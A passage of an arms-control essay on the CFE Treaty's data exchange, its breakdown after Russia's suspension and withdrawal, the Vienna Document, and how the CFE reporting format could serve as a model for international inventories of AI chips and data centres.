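The allies had good reasons to keep reporting. Russia had described its suspension as temporary, and a government that wanted it back had an interest in leaving the procedure intact. The allies could also say that they were meeting their obligations and Russia was not. If they had stopped at once, Russia could have presented the breakdown as mutual. The data were also not highly secret, since the allies had been giving Moscow the same kind of information since 1990.

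But the policy gave Russia little reason to return. Russia could see the location and equipment of each allied brigade in the treaty area and receive notice of changes, while its own brigades were closed to inspection. Resuming would have ended that advantage without giving Russia any more data.

In 2010 the Obama administration drafted a framework for reviving the treaty. The talks collapsed in mid-2011 because Russia would not accept the principle that host countries must consent to foreign forces or resume complying with the original treaty, according to the Kyiv Post.

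### November 2011: stopping the data to one member

On 22 November 2011, 23 days before the next annual returns were due, the United States announced in the Joint Consultative Group that it would no longer send Russia its return or notifications, or accept Russian inspections. Britain and the Netherlands gave notice of the same measures from the same date. NATO's other treaty members also took part, and in December Moldova informed the depositary that it was joining them.

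The measures would last only as long as Russia failed to meet its obligations. Britain said it hoped they would encourage Russia to return. In legal terms they were countermeasures, meaning steps that would normally breach an obligation but that a state may take temporarily to induce another state to stop a breach.

A state could withhold its reports from Russia alone and still send them to the other 28 governments. If Britain had exceeded its tank limit in response to Russia, however, it would also have broken its commitment to other parties, such as Poland and Ukraine. Britain and the United States therefore kept to the numerical limits.

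The measure ended a one-sided benefit while letting the remaining members keep sharing data with one another. A Polish officer could still read the Ukrainian return, and a Romanian team could still inspect in Moldova. The effect on what Russia knew is harder to judge. Belarus, a close Russian ally, still received Western returns and could have passed on copies, and Russia had its own satellites. But Russia could not easily replace inspections, which had let its officers enter allied barracks and question commanders.

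The allies had waited four years before withholding their own data from Russia, which may by then have decided that it could do without the treaty. Russia did not resume reporting. In 2015 it said it would stop attending the Joint Consultative Group, according to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023). Neither sharing data with Russia nor withholding it had worked, probably because the dispute was about NATO enlargement and Russian troops abroad, which mattered much more to Moscow than access to data.

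### The Vienna Document as a substitute

Russia continued to take part in the Vienna Document exchange, which had the same deadline of 15 December and the same date of validity. The document covers all the OSCE states, including those that never joined the CFE Treaty. Each state reports the name, headquarters location, and authorised number of troops and major weapons of every army formation and combat unit down to the brigade or regiment.

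| | CFE Treaty | Vienna Document |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding in law | Political commitment |
| Limits on weapons | Yes | None |
| Depots and storage sites | Listed, with holdings | Not covered |
| Troop numbers by unit | Not in the treaty's charts | Included |
| Notice when a unit's weapons change by 10 per cent | Required | No equivalent |
| Visits to check the data | 15 per cent of objects of verification a year | One evaluation visit a year for every 60 units, up to 15 |

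The invented state's CFE return lists 139 tanks, of which 93 are in the two tank brigades, 40 are in storage at Dolna and six are with the border guards. Its Vienna Document return would list only the 93 in the brigades. It would also place the 4th Tank Brigade's 18 howitzers under the headquarters at Arnfeld, because it has no separate entry for the artillery battalion at Brenk.

The Vienna Document also requires far fewer checks on the data. A state with 180 units that counted under both agreements would have to accept 27 CFE inspections a year but only three Vienna Document evaluation visits. The Vienna Document also allows other states to inspect areas for military activity, but no state has to accept more than three of these inspections a year, which would bring the total to six.

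The Vienna Document covers some things that the CFE returns left out. Participating states report defence plans and budgets, send a calendar of larger exercises and announce at least one major exercise a year. That partly made up for the lack of CFE notices when a brigade left its barracks to train.

The Vienna Document's looser form left more room for selective reporting than the CFE Treaty did. Russia left the BRM-1K, a reconnaissance vehicle, out of its Vienna Document returns, although every other state that had the vehicle declared it as an infantry fighting vehicle. Under the CFE Treaty, another state could have sent inspectors to a regiment to count them. Even so, the Vienna Document gave other governments an official annual list of Russian brigades and their weapons from 2008 to 2022.

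#### What has happened to it since 2022

Russia delivered its last return on 15 December 2021. It described Russian forces on 1 January 2022, less than eight weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The return gave peacetime locations, so it could not show the forces massing near the border. Other parts of the Vienna Document should have revealed the buildup, but Russia did not take part when Ukraine invoked the procedure for explaining unusual military activity, and Belarus did not properly announce the Russian formations gathering on its territory, according to the U.S. Department of State's April 2025 compliance report.

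In January 2024 Russia told the OSCE it would provide no information for that year. It said it was responding to states that had stopped applying the document towards it because of the war, but it also withheld its data from the states that were still sending it theirs. It missed the December 2024 exchange too.

Other states had stopped reporting for their own reasons. Armenia last reported its forces as of January 2020 and blamed its conflict with Azerbaijan. Kyrgyzstan last provided data for 2014 and Uzbekistan for 2003. Turkmenistan has done the opposite and submitted its reports for 2024. Belarus also met its commitments that year.

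Inspections have declined further than reporting. At the end of 2024, Armenia, Poland, Russia and Tajikistan still had official pauses on inspections dating from the COVID-19 pandemic. Tajikistan accepted an inspection anyway, but no state tried to inspect Armenia, Poland or Russia that year. Most of Europe still exchanges information, but the exchange does not cover Russia's army, which most members most want to know about.

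### Withdrawal and suspension, 2023 to 2026

On 9 June 2023 Russia gave notice that it would leave the CFE Treaty on 7 November. It repeated its complaints about NATO enlargement and the unratified adapted treaty, and called Finland's entry into the alliance the "last straw". Finland borders the part of Russia that the treaty covered but had never joined the treaty, so its limits would not have applied to foreign equipment stationed there.

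All 22 NATO members in the treaty responded by notifying the Netherlands that they were suspending it, most of them within weeks. Most argued that Russia's war and withdrawal had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which they had accepted the treaty, and that their remaining duties had become largely one-sided. Four of these governments had told Russia in 2007 and 2008 that the treaty did not provide for suspension. International law accepts a change of circumstances as grounds for suspension only in exceptional cases, so their position was consistent if a large war between treaty members qualified and the disputes of 2007 did not.

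The states that suspended the treaty chose suspension over withdrawal so that they could resume later without negotiating and ratifying a new one. Turkey was the most explicit, describing its decision as "in essence, reversible".

The United States, Britain, France, Italy and the Netherlands suspended the treaty from 7 December 2023, eight days before returns were due, and Romania followed on 14 December. Germany's and Turkey's suspensions took effect on 8 April 2024 and Spain's that autumn. These three were therefore still required to send one another returns in December 2023, but it is unclear whether they did. By December 2024, no NATO member had any reporting duty left.

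States outside NATO left the system one at a time. Georgia suspended the treaty in November 2023. Belarus first suspended it only towards Poland and the Czech Republic, much as NATO's members had done towards Russia, and promised to meet its obligations to everyone else. It suspended the treaty fully in June 2024, and Moldova gave notice the same month. Kazakhstan followed on 2 December 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's record of changes.

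According to NATO's account of conventional arms control, updated in May 2026, Armenia and Azerbaijan have also suspended the treaty, but as of August 2026 the Dutch record had no notice from either country or from Ukraine.

Ukraine was thus the last member in Europe for which the treaty was clearly in operation, although it was fighting the largest war on the continent since 1945. Vyshnevskyi (2026), a political commentator for the Ukrainian news site DSnews, called the situation absurd and argued that suspension would free Ukraine to make new defence agreements with its European partners. On 25 September 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky suspended the 1996 flank agreement by decree. Three days later he sent parliament a bill to suspend the treaty and another declaring that Ukraine did not intend to join certain related agreements. On 3 October the foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that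 the government was seeking adoption of the suspension bill, according to the news agency Ukrinform (2026).

Whatever parliament decides, the annual exchange has almost certainly ended. Twenty-six members have given notice of suspension and Russia has left, so at most Ukraine, Armenia and Azerbaijan could still be obliged to exchange information with one another, and there is no public sign that they do. NATO has also merged the work of its Verification Coordinating Committee into a broader arms control committee.

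In November 2026, European diplomats said their countries were ready to discuss reviving conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia, including limits on missile deployments, according to Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026). Restoring the CFE exchange would be harder than ending a suspension, because Russia is no longer a member. The 26 states could resume by giving notice, but the treaty has no accession clause, so Russia's return would need a new agreement.

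### How old returns lose value

When Russia stopped reporting in December 2007, its latest return described its forces as of 1 January of that year. The allies could still use it to plan inspections, since few barracks close within a year. By the time Russia withdrew from the treaty, the return was almost 17 years old.

While a state reports honestly, its notices of changes of 10 per cent or more keep each unit's entry roughly accurate. After the notices stop, a brigade listed with 100 tanks might have 95, 40 or none, or might no longer exist.

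Entries go out of date faster the more an army reorganises. The table assumes that each year a fixed share of the entries that are still correct becomes wrong because a unit moves, disbands or substantially changes its equipment.

| Years since the return | 5 per cent change each year | 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 per cent still correct | 90 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 3 | 86 per cent | 73 per cent | 51 per cent |
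| 5 | 77 per cent | 59 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 10 | 60 per cent | 35 per cent | 11 per cent |
| 17 | 42 per cent | 17 per cent | 2 per cent |

Real armies change unevenly. In late 2008 Russia began replacing most of its army's divisions with brigades, and much of its 2007 return became obsolete within about a year. The Vienna Document returns showed the new brigades, but not the depots that held equipment from the old divisions.

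Estimates of national totals also become less certain each year after a state stops reporting. Suppose a state's last return lists 1,200 tanks, and other governments' yearly estimates of the net change in its tank numbers may each be wrong by 30 either way. After ten years, the estimated total could be wrong by as much as 300 if every error goes in the same direction, or typically by about 95 if the errors are independent (30 × √10). The larger figure may be the better guide, because analysts who misjudge a factory's output one year are likely to repeat the mistake the next.

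Inspections would have corrected some of these errors. Satellites can partly replace inspections by showing that a barracks is empty, that a new vehicle park has appeared or that rows of tanks have left a storage yard. They are much worse at counting vehicles in sheds, and they cannot show which unit a tank belongs to.

An old return also becomes weaker evidence. When a satellite picture contradicts a current return, other states can demand an explanation. If the return is ten years old, the unit may simply have grown since, and the state has already refused to explain by no longer reporting.

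After a state stops reporting, the site locations it declared stay accurate longest, because barracks, railway ramps and storage sites are expensive to move. An analyst can still use the coordinates in a 2007 return to decide where to point a satellite. The latest official Russian figures on weapons and units are for 1 January 2022. Since then, Russia has lost thousands of armoured vehicles in Ukraine, taken others out of storage and formed new units, and it has reported none of these changes.

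## Using the procedure for inventories of AI chips

Companies train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, that work together for months. If governments agreed to limit this training, each would need to know where the others' chips were. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) gives this as a reason to track chips. Several research groups have proposed that states or companies declare data centres and the chips inside them, much as CFE Treaty members declared barracks and tanks.

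### What the proposals would have states declare

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include a registry of where chips are, and six would track chips from the factory.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for MIRI. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs. The draft measures chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing speed of an H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Each state would have 120 days to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025). Its register would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and how they were connected.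 The state would update the register at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice of any transfer of chips, and a central technical body would have to approve the transfer.

The same paper sets out easier stages that could lead up to this treaty. The second stage is closer to the CFE exchange. The United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres. Other countries could join later, using standard forms.

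*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI report, would have countries report their data centres, count the chips and keep a registry up to date. Inspectors would then look for a random sample of the listed chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, would instead require organisations that own or use thousands of chips to declare both ownership and use. A registry of individual chips is one way to declare ownership. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concentrates on checking what the chips compute. According to the report, rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years, given serious effort.

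The proposals mostly draw their precedents from nuclear arms control. Scher and colleagues also cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Chemical Weapons Convention, but not the CFE Treaty. Baker and colleagues mention the CFE Treaty in one sentence of an appendix, where they call its verification similar to that of nuclear treaties. The comparison below does not appear in any of the proposals.

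The CFE Treaty resembles the chip problem in ways that the main nuclear treaties do not. In 1990 it covered about 195,000 items, most of them in ordinary garrisons, and up to thirty states exchanged figures on them. But the world now has about a hundred times as many AI chips.

### A fixed format and permanent numbers

Most of the CFE charts have an obvious counterpart for chips:

| CFE return | Possible counterpart for chips |
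|---|---|
| Chart I: command structure | Companies and agencies that hold chips, with their parent companies |
| Chart II: overall holdings | National totals by type of chip and in H100-equivalents |
| Chart III: holdings of each unit | Holdings of each company or agency, by type and place |
| Chart IV: equipment outside the armed forces | Chips in warehouses, under repair, awaiting export or awaiting destruction |
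| Chart V: declared sites | Data centres, with coordinates and every holder's chips in each |
| Chart VI: points of entry | The same |

The permanent record number would be at least as useful for AI chips as it was for regiments, because companies change their names, merge and sell data centres to one another. If each holder and each site keeps its number, an analyst can tell the sale of a site from the closure of one site and the opening of another.

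Serial numbers would give more detail than the CFE returns, which listed tanks only by type and quantity. When the invented state's 4th Tank Brigade passed four tanks to the 5th, other governments could see that the 5th had four more tanks but not where they came from. With serial numbers, the same four entries would disappear from one holder's list and appear on another's.

They would also make inspections quicker. Suppose a data centre declares 100,000 chips but has moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. Inspectors who ask to see 300 chips, chosen at random from the list, have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This test cannot reveal undeclared chips, because they are not on the list. To find those, inspectors would have to pick machines at random in the building and look up their serial numbers in the register.

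The return should list chips by type, as Chart III did for tanks. The type matters even more for chips than for tanks, because chips improve much faster. A company that replaces 100,000 chips with 100,000 others twice as fast has doubled its computing power, although the count is unchanged.

### How often, and to whom

Scher and colleagues put the working life of an AI chip at only a few years. If it is four years, owners replace about a quarter of their chips each year. Without notices of changes, a declaration valid on 1 January would be about 6 per cent out of date after 90 days and about a quarter out of date by December. A yearly exchange is therefore too slow for chips, though it might be enough for data centres, which take longer to build and are harder to move.

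The draft agreement does not set a common date for the figures. Each state would update its register within 90 days of its last update, so a chip sold from one country to another might appear in both registers or in neither. The CFE Treaty required every return to give figures for the same day. Applying that rule to chips, for example with figures for the first day of each quarter, would remove this problem.

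The number of notices looks manageable. The world has about 20 million AI chips. If each lasts four years, makers would have to deliver at least five million a year to keep the stock constant. If they shipped these in lots of 1,000, states would have to give about 5,000 notices a year.

The two systems differ most in who receives the data. Under the CFE Treaty, Luxembourg received the same Soviet data as the United States. Under the draft, each state would send its register to the central technical body, which would pass everything on to the United States and China without filtering it. The draft gives the other members no equivalent right. A smaller state would have to trust the two largest powers to find and report violations, including each other's. The CFE arrangement was better for states with few intelligence resources, but it also allowed 29 foreign governments to lose or misuse the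 figures.

### Private owners and remote users

Armies owned nearly all the equipment in the CFE returns, so a defence ministry could order its units to count it. Most AI chips belong to companies, so a government would first need a law requiring them to report their chips. Its return could then be wrong because either the government or a company had lied. Governments have passed such laws for other treaties, as the United States did in 1998 to make its chemical industry comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

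Companies would also worry about their secrets. Baker and colleagues think that a list of who owns which chips is much less sensitive than a record of what the chips do, which could include the AI models themselves. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But a chip inventory reveals more than a list of barracks does. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, warns that monitors could learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

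Suppose an American company owns 20,000 chips in a Norwegian data centre and rents them to a laboratory in Japan. Under the CFE rule, the owner's state would report them, as the United States reported its tanks in Germany. The draft instead makes each state responsible for clusters within its jurisdiction, which suits chips better because only Norway can send its police into the building. The adapted CFE treaty of 1999 would have required both the owner and the host to report ground equipment. If both Norway and the United States reported the 20,000 chips, other states could check one report against the other.

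Neither report would mention the laboratory in Japan. The CFE returns could treat a tank's location as a guide to the threat because a tank has to be near the place where it fights, but someone on another continent can use a chip without moving it. For the same reason, an area of application would make no sense for chips. Soviet weapons moved beyond the Urals were of little immediate use in Europe, whereas a company could move its chips out of a treaty area and keep using them as before.

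Inspectors would also need to check how the chips are used. A regiment with 31 tanks remains a tank regiment all year, but a data centre might be used to answer customers' questions one week and to train a prohibited model the next. An inspection that finds every declared chip in place does not show what the chips did before the team arrived. The proposals therefore add checks on use, such as cameras, power meters or rerunning part of the declared work, for which the CFE Treaty offers no precedent.

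### Suppliers' records

Comparing the supplier's report with the recipient's was one of the weaker CFE checks, because it failed whenever both sides left out a transfer, as Russia and Armenia did.

For chips, this comparison could be the strongest check, because so few companies make them. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms make the high-speed memory these chips need, and only one, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The makers know how many chips they have sold and to whom, whatever the buyer's government declares.

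Suppose a state that makes no chips declared 400,000 last year. Chipmakers' records show that they delivered 150,000 to buyers there during the year. The state also imported 10,000 used chips, sold 20,000 abroad and destroyed 40,000 under supervision. It should now have 500,000, so if it declares 470,000, other governments can ask about the 30,000 difference. In the same check on tanks, the declaring state supplied every figure, whereas here the figure for the largest change comes from companies in other countries.

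Chip makers' records could also supply an independent starting figure, which was missing in November 1990. Scher and colleagues propose testing each state's first declaration against sales records from the previous few years, with foreign inspectors checking samples.

But supply records show who bought a chip, not necessarily where it is. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten report, traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips (78 per cent) to the companies that own them. Its catalogue of large data centres, compiled from public sources, accounts for only 15 per cent of the chips. A government could require companies to disclose the other locations, but it would have to know which companies to ask. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

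The check is also weaker for a country that makes its own chips. China has a growing chip industry, and for chips that Chinese companies make and sell at home, both sets of records would come from China. Unless inspectors could monitor the factories, other governments would be in the same position as they were with Soviet tanks. Scher and colleagues propose such monitoring, and a halt to production at any plant where monitoring is not possible. Fear of exposing industrial secrets kept observers away from factory gates under the CFE Treaty, and chip makers guard their secrets at least as closely.

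### Notice of changes

The CFE's 10 per cent rule would not work for the largest data centres, because a site with 100,000 chips could add 9,999 without notice. The European Union plans AI "gigafactories" with about that many chips each, according to CEPA's *What the US EU 40 Billion Chip Deal Means*.

On the assumptions Scher and colleagues use, 10,000 unreported H100s could complete the largest training run their draft allows, 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, in about 28 hours. Sixteen H100s, the most that can go undeclared under the draft, would need two years.

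Under a 10 per cent rule alone, a site with 20 chips would have to report adding two. A fixed threshold of 1,000 chips would solve the problem at large sites, but a medium-sized site with 1,000 chips could almost double its inventory without notice. The table combines the two rules. A site must report a change of 10 per cent or 1,000 chips, whichever is smaller, but need not report a change of fewer than 16.

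| Chips at the site | Smallest reportable change at 10 per cent | With a fixed number of 1,000 | With both rules and a minimum of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 1,000 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

These thresholds should count H100-equivalents, so that replacing old chips with faster ones also triggers a notice. A state could still add 999 H100-equivalents at each of 50 large sites, or 49,950 in all, without giving notice. The rule therefore also needs a threshold for the national total, as the adapted CFE treaty had for the number of tanks in each territory.

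The draft agreement avoids thresholds for transfers by requiring notice of every one, and advance notice is more useful than a later report. Its weak point is the lower limit of 16 for declaring a cluster. Without a further rule, an owner of 160 H100s could avoid declaring any by putting 16 in each of ten buildings. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore forbids splitting a cluster to escape the rule, and treats chips in separate places as one cluster if fast connections link them. This is stricter than the CFE Treaty's 15-kilometre rule, which let a state choose whether to count a nearby battalion separately, but it would be harder to enforce because inspectors would have to find the ten buildings first.

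### Inspection quotas

The CFE quotas gave states a reason to have fewer objects of verification, and the Soviet number fell by more than a third around the time of signature. A quota based on the number of data centres would likewise give states a reason to have fewer data centres.

At the CFE rate of 15 per cent, a state with one million chips in 100 data centres of 10,000 each would have to accept 15 inspections a year. If it moved the chips into ten data centres of 100,000 each, its quota would fall to one or two. Each visit would cover ten times as many chips, so inspectors would reach the same share of the total on average, but in some years they would see only one site.

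Unlike merging tank sites, merging chip sites would also help the other side. Large data centres are easy to find from their size and power supply, and Scher and colleagues want states to move small clusters into fewer, monitored sites. A good rule would let a state merge sites without reducing the number of inspections it must accept. If the quota were one inspection a year for every 50,000 chips, a state with a million chips would have to accept 20 a year before and after the merger. In 1990, NATO similarly proposed that quotas reflect the number of weapons.

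Such a rule would reward underreporting, because a state that declared only 800,000 of its chips would face 16 inspections instead of 20. Chip makers' records would limit this kind of cheating, whereas nobody had comparable records for tanks.

The CFE experience with site boundaries applies directly to data centres, where several companies often rent halls. If each hall were a separate site, escorts could keep inspectors out of the corridors and the hall next door, as Russian escorts in 1992 restricted inspectors' movement between units on one installation. The format should therefore define a site as everything inside the outer fence, whoever rents it.

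The CFE rule that let escorts keep inspectors out of buildings with narrow doors would not work for AI chips, which fit through any door. Inspectors would need access to far more rooms or some other proof that the rooms held no chips.

The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected undeclared sites a year in each country. Each inspection would need the consent of a council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. A CFE state could also refuse a challenge inspection, but it had to do so openly.

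### The case against the precedent

Sceptics can argue that states filed CFE returns because of the political settlement at the end of the Cold War, and that Russia stopped reporting once it no longer valued that settlement. On this view, the charts and record numbers were the easy part, and copying them would achieve little between two governments that do not already want an agreement.

Daley's argument about AI supports this, holding that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists". A country that expects a lasting advantage from being first has little reason to let its rival monitor it. The CFE ceilings, by contrast, were equal for both groups, and neither side expected a few hundred more tanks to give it a lasting advantage.

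Daley also describes how the technical and political problems make each other worse. States limit access because they fear espionage, which leaves doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more access. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

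The sceptics are right that a reporting format cannot create an agreement, but the CFE record does not support the stronger claim that the procedure is worthless without a settled peace. Member states had carried out about 6,000 inspections by 2008, according to the Arms Control Association. Armenia and Azerbaijan kept sending returns, though incomplete ones, throughout their unresolved conflict. The other members kept exchanging data for about 15 years after Russia stopped. An article in Arms Control Today (2025) suggested that the treaty's definitions, procedures and verification rules could one day serve as a model for a ceasefire in Ukraine.

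That reply is weaker for chips in two respects. When Russia left the exchange, the other 29 states could still learn from one another's returns. If either the United States or China left a chip exchange, the remaining returns would omit one of the two countries that mattered most. Old returns would also lose value sooner. The locations of data centres would stay useful, as those of Russian barracks did, but within about four years hardly any of the listed chips would still be in use.

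On the other hand, chip suppliers would have leverage that nobody had over Russia, which built its own tanks. Under the draft agreement, members would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making machines to states outside it, which would hurt most countries because they depend on imported chips. A state that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but a major power would probably keep its clusters running anyway. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

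The timing of the first CFE exchange suggests that states could use the procedure before any political settlement on AI. States handed over their figures in November 1990, five years before the limits took effect, so they learned early that they disagreed about naval tanks. Daley recommends short rounds of joint testing before governments fix their positions. The United States and China could each fill in the same charts for a few data centres and compare the results with the chip makers' sales records. They would soon find out whether they meant the same thing by a chip, a cluster and a site.
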